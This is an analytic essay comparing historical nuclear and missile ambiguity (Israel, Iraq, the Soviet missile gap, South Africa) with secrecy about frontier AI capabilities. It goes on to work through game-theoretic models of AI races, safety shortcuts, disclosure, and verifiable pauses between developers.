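The 1973 war is weak evidence that Israel's ambiguity about its nuclear weapons was a mistake. Egypt and Syria fought mainly over the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. They could have been certain that Israel had the bomb and still doubted that it would use it over either territory, so an open declaration would probably have left them fighting much the same war. Britain's nuclear arsenal was no secret in 1982, and Argentina still invaded the Falkland Islands. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged Egypt and Syria from a deeper invasion, but the limited fighting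 doesn't prove it, because they may never have wanted to go further.

The argument that Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons helped it avoid sanctions is stronger than the argument that the silence prevented war. Other governments could avoid responding officially to an arsenal that Israel had not announced. But the silence didn't stop Iraq from later trying to build its own bomb.

### Iraq's deterrence by doubt

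Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone. When someone suggested removing all of other countries' doubts, he refused because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this policy "deterrence by doubt."

Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, might have taken advantage of Iraqi weakness, while the United States feared Iraqi strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state facing one adversary inclined to attack if it seems weak and another inclined to attack pre-emptively if it seems strong. In the model, ambiguity can be the state's best policy, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons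 therefore wasn't obviously foolish. It may have helped deter Iran, although the lack of an Iranian attack is weak evidence of this, since Iran had other reasons to avoid a second war.

The policy failed with the United States, which believed that Iraq still had the weapons and invaded in March 2003. Knowing that Iraq was disarmed would have removed Washington's reason to invade if it was a tough dove, but not if it was a hawk. The American case for war relied heavily on the weapons, so proof that they were gone would at least have made the war harder to justify.

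Iraq could not easily supply that proof by 2003. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but American officials argued that Iraq was hiding them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, inspectors never err and everyone believes them. Saddam had encouraged doubt for years, which made it much harder to dispel when he needed to.

### Khrushchev's missile boasts

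After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The boast was a bluff, but it depended on ambiguity, because outsiders couldn't inspect such a large, closed country.

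American intelligence agencies struggled to count the Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) still could not confirm any launch site outside the Soviet test range. The estimates varied widely:

| Estimate of operational Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Number |
|---|---|
| Air Force, spring 1961 | 200 |
| CIA, spring 1961 | 50 to 100 |
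| Army and Navy, spring 1961 | 50 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Launchers for the first-generation missile, by later count | 4 |

The spring figures come from a CIA briefing, and the September estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, write that by 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. The Soviet figure fits a later American estimate, also published by the State Department, which put the first-generation missile at only four launchers, all at one complex. Officials didn't know that in September 1961. If the figure of 40 American missiles is right, they would have seen a lead of between 1.6 to one and four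 to one, when it was really about ten to one.

The United States built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to its mistaken belief that it was behind, which is part of the explanation. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) points to the real surge in Soviet missile development and space flight from the summer of 1957, which would have alarmed Americans even if Khrushchev had said nothing.

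American secrecy also helped the error persist. A National Park Service history of the period explains that the Eisenhower administration couldn't publicly deny the gap without exposing its spying, and that Richard Nixon refused to use the evidence in his 1960 campaign against John F. Kennedy. But the history overstates how much the government knew when it says that spying and photographs had already proved Soviet weakness. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that no ICBMs were hidden in Siberia came only from a satellite mission in late 1961.

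The Kennedy administration's next actions are the best guide to how an informed United States would have behaved. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Kennedy learned at the start of September 1961 that an earlier estimate of 50 to 100 operational Soviet missiles was "probably too high". The US build-up continued anyway, perhaps because the government wanted a comfortable lead and so had no strong reason to stop. Accurate information in 1958, before the build-up was under way, might have delayed it or made it smaller.

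The boasts brought the Soviet Union little visible benefit. There is no sign that they stopped any planned American attack. They helped to alarm a richer rival when the Soviets could pose only a "symbolic" threat, as Khrushchev later admitted in a remark quoted by Weapons and Warfare. The Soviets then had to build in earnest, and American analysts expected them to have 205 to 235 operational launchers by mid-1964.

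### South Africa's secret and Sputnik's publicity

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, before dismantling them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy avoided a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. They describe the 1979 weapon as thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission devices.

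It is hard to say who would have raced to build nuclear weapons in response to South Africa's. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, and South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building any. South Africa's refusal to let international inspectors into its reactors made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. If the superpowers had known the full extent of the programme, they would probably have punished South Africa more severely, and an attack on its facilities would have been a remote possibility. But secrecy can't have deterred anyone who did not suspect that the bombs existed.

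Sputnik was the opposite case, a public demonstration that made a rival speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States knew of the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and that President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American one. After the launch, he made Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project, more urgent. A Vanguard test failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958 on an army rocket instead.

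The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik, so it must already have had most of what it needed. Sputnik mainly changed its priorities. If American officials had privately learned the Soviet schedule in the summer of 1957, they might have launched sooner, or they might have decided that coming second didn't matter. A private report would not have caused the public alarm that made second place so embarrassing.

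### What separated success from failure

How a rival responds to ambiguity about a weapon depends heavily on what it fears most. Doubt can deter a government that mainly fears being attacked, as Saddam Hussein hoped it would deter Iran. But it can provoke a government that is more afraid of the weapon existing at all, which was the fear the United States cited about Iraq. If a state has more than one enemy, the same ambiguity can have both effects at once.

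Doubt is also more dangerous when the rival can build weapons of its own. The United States had the money and factories to respond to an imagined Soviet lead, which South Africa's neighbours lacked. A rival that can afford to build may prepare for a high estimate, since falling behind seems worse than overspending. Forecasts of Soviet growth made this worse. The Army and Navy had predicted that the Soviets would have 200 ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. A planner who took the highest forecast seriously would have wanted a very large force, whatever the Soviets had at the time.

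More information doesn't always calm such a rival, as Sputnik showed. It helps when it shows that the danger is smaller than feared, but it can start a race when it shows that the other side is slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues built a formal model of this difference.

Researchers also disagree about how much a state should reveal to deter rivals. LaMonica cites work by Vicki Bier and colleagues, who found that partial secrecy can deter better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. A defender might publish its total spending on defences but not where the gaps are, so that an attacker cannot be sure of finding one. He also cites Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, whose models show that uncertainty about military strength generally makes war more likely. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sartori told LaMonica that her models left out how disclosure helps an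 enemy counter a weapon, which is the problem that Green and Long's theory addresses.

The historical cases support only modest conclusions because there are few of them and the motives in several are disputed. Successful deterrence is also harder to spot than failure, since a government that decides not to attack may leave no record of that decision. Finally, the sample excludes any secret weapons that nobody discovered.

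### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles gave the United States reasons to spy and to build weapons, but spies could not steal the missile force itself. Even with copied plans, the United States would still have had to build the missiles. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, however, has the model and needs only enough computing power to run it. An AI developer that hints at a remarkable internal model is therefore advertising something that a rival state could take for itself.

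AI is harder to fit into Green and Long's scheme than stealth or submarine tracking. A rival can repair one software flaw, but the model that found it can look for others. This favours disclosure, because Anthropic could announce what Mythos Preview could do without making the model useless, as long as it kept the unrepaired flaws secret. But a leading model may be unique for only a few months, and competitors respond quickly once they know something is possible, which is a reason to keep quiet about how the model was built.

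Companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the weapons in the historical cases. A company can't retaliate against a foreign state with missiles or sanctions, so uncertainty about what its model can do deters an attack only if the attacker expects the company's government to use the model or respond in some other way. That government may also be unsure what the company has. Khrushchev meant his boasts for Washington, but companies often aim theirs at investors or customers.

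AI capabilities are also harder to verify than missiles were. In 1961 satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and fixed. A satellite can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but it can't show whether the model inside can break into a power grid. A developer can also run its most important tests without any outward sign. Doubt about a model may therefore last longer than doubt about missiles did, and a developer that wants to prove its model is harmless may find this as difficult as Iraq did.

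A nuclear weapon can deter rivals for decades while in storage, but a model is worth little to its developer until someone uses it. Rivals can test the model if the developer sells access to it. Even if the developer uses it only in-house, employees see what it can do, and faster progress in the company's next products may reveal its capabilities. A developer can therefore keep a valuable model's capabilities ambiguous for a while, but probably not for as long as Israel has kept silent about its nuclear weapons.

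## Does not knowing a rival's strength make a race more reckless?

Khrushchev's boasts helped push the United States into building more missiles. A government or company unsure of a rival's strength can also respond by taking less care with its own work. An AI developer, for instance, might shorten the safety tests it runs before its staff start using a new model. Game theorists study this choice with models of a single race between companies or states, in which each side chooses its level of caution once. In these models, hiding capabilities makes some races safer and others more dangerous, depending largely on how reliably a small lead wins the race.

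### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins.

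The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which hurts every team equally. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad.

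The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that abandons all safety gains one unit of performance. If µ is 3, the most capable team possible is three units ahead of the least capable, so cutting corners can close at most a third of that gap. If µ is 0.5, a weak team that abandons safety can beat a strong, careful one.

Armstrong and colleagues compare private and public information with a third case, in which teams don't know even their own capability. Their formulas for two teams give these results:

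| What a team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | Disaster risk if µ = 3 and η = 1 | Disaster risk if µ = 1 and η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / 2η | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own, x (private) | x / (1 + η) | 15% | 56% |
| Both, with a gap of Δ (public) | Δ / η for the leader | 30% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing are cautious because they have no reason to think that lowering safety will decide the race. Suppose µ is 3, η is 1, and both teams start at full safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about a third of a percentage point. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and each of those wins now carries an extra 1% risk of disaster. That risk takes half a percentage point off its chance of winning without a disaster, which is more than it gained, so it does better to stay at full safety.

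A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. Lowering safety makes a victory more dangerous, so a weak team, which will probably lose anyway, gives up less by doing it than a strong team would. Disasters therefore occur when a weak team wins, which in this version of the model can happen only if its rival is even weaker. When µ is 3 and η is 1, every team with a capability of at least 2 takes full care. Both teams fall below 2 in 44% of races, and the winner of those races causes a disaster a third of the time on average, which gives the 15% in the table.

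When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead, Δ. If the leader wins with a safety of S, the weaker team, or laggard, has an expected payoff of (1 − η)S. The laggard won't cut its own safety below (1 − η)S, because winning that way would give it a lower payoff than losing. The leader can therefore raise its safety until a laggard at that minimum would catch up with it. This happens at S = Δ/η, which is the formula in the table.

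Suppose η is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.45. The leader chooses a safety of 0.5, which makes the chance of a safe outcome one half. The laggard values a rival's safe victory at 0.1, so it can expect 0.05 if it lets the leader win. To catch up, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, and a victory that dangerous would also be worth only 0.05. With a lead of 0.09, the same formula gives the leader a safety of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. The risk falls to 50% with a lead of 0.45 and to zero at 0.9, when the laggard has no worthwhile way to compete.

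Making capabilities public can therefore raise the risk in one race and lower it in another. Suppose again that µ = 3 and η = 1, and that the two teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If each knows only its own capability, both take full care and there is no risk. If they learn how close they are, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2. Under secrecy, the stronger team assumes its rival is probably better and chooses a safety of 0.5. If it learns how far ahead it is, it raises its safety to 0.8, which cuts the risk from 50% to 20%.

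Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, whether public information raises or lowers the risk depends on µ and η. The paper's abstract states that the danger rises the more teams know about each other, but under its formulas public information is safer in the last column of the table. Secrecy is safer when capability matters a lot, because a pair of weak teams is rarer than a pair of closely matched ones. If µ rises from 3 to 6 while η stays at 1, the risk falls from 15% to 4% with private information, but only from 30% to 16% with public information.

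Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, µ at 3 and η at 1, the risk is 40% when no team knows any team's capability, 50% when each team knows only its own, and 54% when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability, where a larger field can make a weak winner less likely. If µ is 5 and η is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

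### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the precipice* the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that research is less predictable than that, and they replace the rule with a probability. Their model has two states. State 1 has capability x₁ and safety s₁, so its performance is k₁ = x₁ − s₁, and state 2's performance k₂ works the same way. The chance that state 1 wins is

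1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the two states do. With m at 1, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time. It wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain and the results of Armstrong and colleagues return.

Decisiveness changes how much a state gains by cutting corners. When decisiveness is low, the race is close to a coin toss, and a state that lowers its safety makes disaster more likely while hardly improving its chance of winning, so both states remain careful. If the two states know that they are exactly equal, each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness and η is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, they take full care until m reaches about 2.2. Safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5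 and to 0.22 when m is 10.

For unequal states, Emery-Xu and colleagues have no such short formula, but solving their equations numerically with η at 0.9 gives the following disaster risks under public information:

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Leader certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 55% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 18% | 0 |

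Luck makes close races much less dangerous, since neither state can be confident that a little recklessness will win it the race. It makes very unequal races slightly more dangerous, because a reckless laggard has some chance of winning. Close races produce most of the danger when states know each other's capabilities, so adding luck reduces the overall risk considerably.

Adding luck to the race does less to reduce risk when capabilities are private. A weak state can't tell whether its rival is far ahead, so it keeps cutting corners on safety in races it would give up if it knew the gap. With luck, the weak state also sometimes beats a strong and careful rival, which never happens when the better performer always wins. Rivals who know they are close respond strongly to luck because a small cut in safety affects the result most when the race is even.

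Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, this happens above about m = 6. Below that, the states are safer if they can see each other's capabilities. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is no more dangerous than one with private information, whatever the value of m.

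The number 6 is specific to that example and would change with µ and η. For these values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give almost the same risk, 49%, whether information is private or public, so the choice makes little difference once the leader is certain to win. If µ is 1 and η is 0.5, public information is safer even then. In the model, making information public increases the risk only when decisiveness is high, and not always then.

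### How decisive is the race to build AI?

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, but the switching point implies specific odds of winning. With m at 6, a developer that lowered its safety by a tenth would win 65% of its races against an equal rival that didn't. If µ is 1.44, the average gap between two developers is 0.48, and a leader that far ahead would beat an equally careful rival about 95% of the time. In the example, secrecy is safer only if the winner of an AI race is at least that predictable.

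In a plain-language summary of their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that Armstrong and colleagues' model probably doesn't fit the AI race. The model predicts that companies will cut corners on safety when they know each other's capabilities, but leading AI companies regularly published theirs and still invested heavily in safety. The summary also gives an example of a laggard missing its chance to catch up. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, although Soviet scientists had already discovered that it would work and failed to apply the discovery. It is hard to win a race by effort alone when the outcome depends on recognizing which discoveries are useful.

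The companies' behaviour is weak evidence for low decisiveness, because low enmity would produce the same behaviour. A company that expects to stay in business after a competitor succeeds has less reason to take risks, however predictable the research is. The companies may also have thought the decisive stage was still years away.

Other features of AI suggest higher decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and when developers know how resources turn into results. Frontier models fit both conditions fairly well, since each generation builds on the last and measured progress has followed a fairly regular trend. METR also estimates that Anthropic is developing at nearly twice its old pace. If AI is responsible for much of that increase, a small lead might grow by itself. A company with slightly better models would do research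 slightly faster, and its rivals would find it harder to overtake it by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon. It raised spending sharply and later went ahead with its first test, even though one of its physicists, Edward Teller, had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This is an imperfect test of the theory, because the war was also increasing enmity towards Germany, and Teller's colleagues had calculated before the test that his fear was very unlikely to come true.

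A developer chooses how safe to be before it knows the outcome, so its belief about decisiveness matters more than the true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example was the excitement about large language models in 2023, when they could cite a survey that put human-level AI decades away. That example looks weaker now that models can finish some software tasks that take a person a week, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. Executives who are convinced that the next model will settle the race have a reason to test less, even if they are wrong.

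Winning is probably also less decisive between companies than between states. Customers can change suppliers every few months, and a company that falls behind in September can lead again in December. A race between companies therefore has no obvious finish line, and it is hard to say what a lead wins. Governments that expect someone to gain a decisive strategic advantage do believe in a finish line, so they would be more likely to see a narrow gap as a reason to hurry. Publishing test scores could therefore be dangerous between states even if publishing the same scores is harmless among companies.

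### The size of the prize

Enmity makes a race more dangerous whatever the rivals know. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. One is existing hostility. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is the technology itself. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because they would lose little by coming second.

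Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the second source with a simple calculation in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of an AI that could replace human thinking at most tasks. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4, and accelerating while the rival develops normally raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains that country 20% of the difference of 6, or 1.2. If the expected loss to each country from the shared danger of acceleration is less than 1.2, both accelerate. If the loss is greater, both can keep to normal development, although each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

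Making second place more valuable reduces the temptation to accelerate. If second place were worth 8, the gain from accelerating would be only 0.4. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and acknowledge that real governments don't, so their model can't show whether secrecy helps. It does show that governments can make a race safer without knowing whether secrecy helps.

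Sharing the winnings would have a similar effect on companies. Bova and colleagues study a proposal for AI developers to promise part of any enormous future profits to good causes. If enmity is 0.9, and each company pledges half the prize and considers the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, their formula lowers the effective enmity to 0.56. When both capabilities are public and the leader is 0.45 ahead, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the disaster risk falls from 50% to 20%. This works only if the companies trust the winner to pay, and a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology might be hard to sue if it refused.

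### Would rivals choose to hide their strength?

In the models so far, teams can't choose what others learn about them, but the formulas can be used to calculate which information rule each team would prefer if the rule applied to everyone. When µ is 3 and η is 1, the strongest possible team has an expected payoff of 1 under private information and 0.83 under public information. Teams with a capability below 1 do equally well under both, and no team gains from public information. When µ is 1 and η is 0.5, every team prefers public information, which raises the strongest team's expected payoff from 0.67 to 0.75 and the weakest team's from 0.17 to 0.38.

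In both examples, the safer rule is also the one that no team would oppose. That may make a common rule easier to negotiate, but a state that can decide alone may still want to see its rival's capabilities while hiding its own.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows why states might hide their strength even when this is dangerous. In its models, two states start with no secrets, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. If the talks fail, they go to war. Each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested. If its strength were predictable, the other state could offer just enough to make fighting unattractive, and the first would get little in return for its spending. But a state that has to guess its rival's strength sometimes offers too little, which leads to a war both would have preferred to avoid.

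Meirowitz and Sartori model military bargaining rather than a technology race, and their models have no safety level. Their result still matters here because it implies that states are likely to choose secrecy when left to decide for themselves. If the AI race is only moderately decisive, states may hide their capabilities to get better terms from each other and so end up in the more dangerous situation in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

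States might, however, find a pause easier to keep if secrecy makes them less sure who is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conjecture this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* but leave it for future work. They model two states that can either race to build an AI far beyond human ability or pause to make it as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Unlike the earlier models, theirs allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

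Their equations support the conjecture in at least one case. Suppose the race is highly decisive (m = 10), the winner takes everything and one state leads by 0.3. If both know which is ahead, the one behind will break a joint pause unless a catastrophe would be about four times as bad for it as victory would be good. If each instead thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, neither gains by breaking the pause, even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than losing. This is because a state that knows it is behind has little to lose by racing, while one that might be ahead could endanger a victory it would have had anyway.

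### What hiding a model leaves unchanged

The pause in that example holds because neither state knows its own position. In the race models, too, races are safest when nobody knows even their own capability. A developer can't create that situation by hiding its AI models, because it still has its own test results. Deliberate ambiguity is closer to the private-information case, in which each developer knows only its own capability, so the useful comparison is between that case and the one in which capabilities are public.

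Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case in 2013 by noting that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Some of that ignorance remains, as METR's difficulty in measuring recent models shows. But a company that can compare its internal model with everything its competitors sell has a fair idea of its relative strength. Better testing could make a race more dangerous if developers kept the results to themselves, because they would move from general ignorance towards private information, where each knows only its own strength.

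Real rivals also have more options than the models include. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability and budget at the start, so a worried state can lower its safety but can't spend more, spy on its rival or publish its results. They acknowledge these limits and advise readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs. Rivals may also behave differently if they can watch and respond to each other over time.

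The basic model probably understates the danger in one respect, because it counts only the winner's safety, and a developer that comes second may also have built something hazardous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides affect the outcome, the risk rises whether information is absent, private or public. A state's own care then protects it less, because a careless rival can still cause a disaster, so the state takes less care.

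The model also assumes that rivals may be uncertain but are never deceived, a simplification that matters more for developers that exaggerate. Rivals know the true range of possible capabilities, and under public information they know the exact gap. Applying the model's formula for public information to a mistaken belief suggests that the most dangerous boast comes from a developer that is far behind. If enmity and the true lead were both 0.9, a leader that was certain to win would take full care. If the laggard convinced the leader that the gap was only 0.09, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1. The laggard would probably still lose, but the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 90%.

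## Can rivals slow down together when they cannot see each other's unreleased models?

Real companies can watch each other and react, unlike the sides in the one-shot race models, so each might agree to slow down as long as the others do. But they can't test each other's unreleased models, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is cheating.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter emphasized verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan begins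 with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said at the World Economic Forum in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said there that he would prefer that as well, but he pointed to the main obstacle, which is that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what such an agreement would need. They model two companies but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

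### When news of a stop travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop a technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still developing, both face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader has got. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

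Suppose each company immediately sees when the other stops developing. The last one still developing then weighs the gain from continuing against the risk. If another month of progress would raise its profit by 5% but carries a 6% chance of disaster, it does better to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never advances past the point where the risk of disaster matches the percentage gain in profit. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans where neither company could do better by changing only its own. A company that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

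The risk ceiling is still higher than the companies would choose together. Suppose a month of a company's own progress raises its profit by 5% and a month of its rival's progress lowers it by 2%. When both advance, each gains 3%, so both would be better off stopping when the monthly risk reached 3%. They continue until the risk reaches 5% because each ignores the profit its progress takes from the other.

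Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh call the speed of detection ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. A company that stops first falls behind during the delay, while its rival's progress continues to risk disaster. If news is slow enough, stopping first is worse than racing, and two companies that each expect the other to race forever will both race until disaster strikes. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, but neither company gains by stopping first.

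If detection is fast enough, the companies won't race forever, but each will still hope the other stops first, because the second to stop ends up ahead. Both may overshoot the ceiling while they wait. They won't wait long, since the second to stop gains only the progress it makes before learning that the first has stopped, while every extra month of joint racing takes away a substantial share of each company's value. When detection is fast, halving the average delay roughly halves the upper limit on the expected overshoot. This result assumes that a rival's progress never stops hurting profits and that the hazard doesn't grow without limit.

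In the main example, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. Future profit loses value at a rate of 0.1, and the hazard is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before it ends in disaster. Racing forever can then sustain itself only if companies take at least 15 units on average to learn that a rival has stopped. If the hazard is 0.6, this minimum delay falls to 7 units. So when the danger is milder, companies need to hear about a stop sooner to rule out endless racing.

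### Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop

In the model so far, each company is sure that the other will stop once stopping makes sense. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a "crazy" rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. This could be a company whose leaders are convinced that the danger is imaginary. Trust here is the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

If the hazard is 1 and the average delay is two units, the outcome depends on which of three ranges trust falls in. Below 8.7%, both companies race forever in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, willing companies can stop together on an agreed date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above 17.4%, a company would rather stop first than keep racing against a rival that is waiting for news. The chance that two willing companies never stop then has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises.

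Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. The table below, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows what happens when trust is 8.3%. Values are multiples of a company's current profit per unit of time. If both stop at once, each company is worth 10. A company that stops while its rival never does is worth 0.74. Stopping on the agreed date is therefore worth 8.3% of 10 plus 91.7% of 0.74, or 1.51.

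| Plan | Average delay 3.3 | Average delay 1 | Average delay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Ignore the date and stop only on news that the rival has stopped | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first and hope that the rival follows | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When the average delay is 3.3 units, a company does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because a company that waits may keep racing long after its rival stops. Shortening the delay to one unit reduces the loss from waiting enough to make it the better plan. Each company would then wait for the other, so neither would stop on the agreed date. Since stopping first is still worse than racing, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever.

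When the delay is half a unit, a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to justify the risk. Early stopping becomes possible again, but now one company stops first and the other follows. In this example, stopping on an agreed date no longer works once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls to about 0.56.

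Just past that point, the guarantee is weak. With a delay of half a unit and 8.3% trust, the chance that two willing companies never stop could still be as high as 90%. At 15% trust, that upper limit falls to about 23%.

These trust levels are very low because the danger in the example is extreme. With a milder hazard of 0.6 and an average delay of two units, both companies race forever unless trust is at least 38%. Faster monitoring can still backfire at this hazard. At 35% trust, early stopping is impossible when the average delay is between about 1.8 and 3.8 units, but possible when it is a little shorter or longer. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if companies were relying on an agreed date and had little trust in each other.

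Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, expressed almost no trust in China when he said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Monitoring can't help a government that is certain of this. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, both sides race forever if trust is below 4.7%, even with instant detection. But Fudenberg and Koh treat the initial level of trust as given, while real monitoring could raise it by showing that a rival had kept smaller promises. Their model may therefore underestimate what monitoring can achieve over several years.

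### Slowing to the speed of safety work

Amodei proposed slower development and explicitly did not call for a permanent halt. Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each company can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. A company may not notice that its rival has sped up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it may not notice that its rival has stopped.

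A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady speed g, which is below 1, so a company that races will eventually pass it. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, both companies face a hazard, which may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause doesn't end the danger immediately. If g is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 above the threshold, the leader has to pause for 0.4 units of time before the threshold catches up.

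If A₁ and A₂ are the two companies' capabilities, company 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α measures how much a company gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Disaster ends both companies' profits. Pacing means that both develop at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold. In the example below, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, and future profit loses value at a rate r of 3. The hazard is constant once a company is above the threshold.

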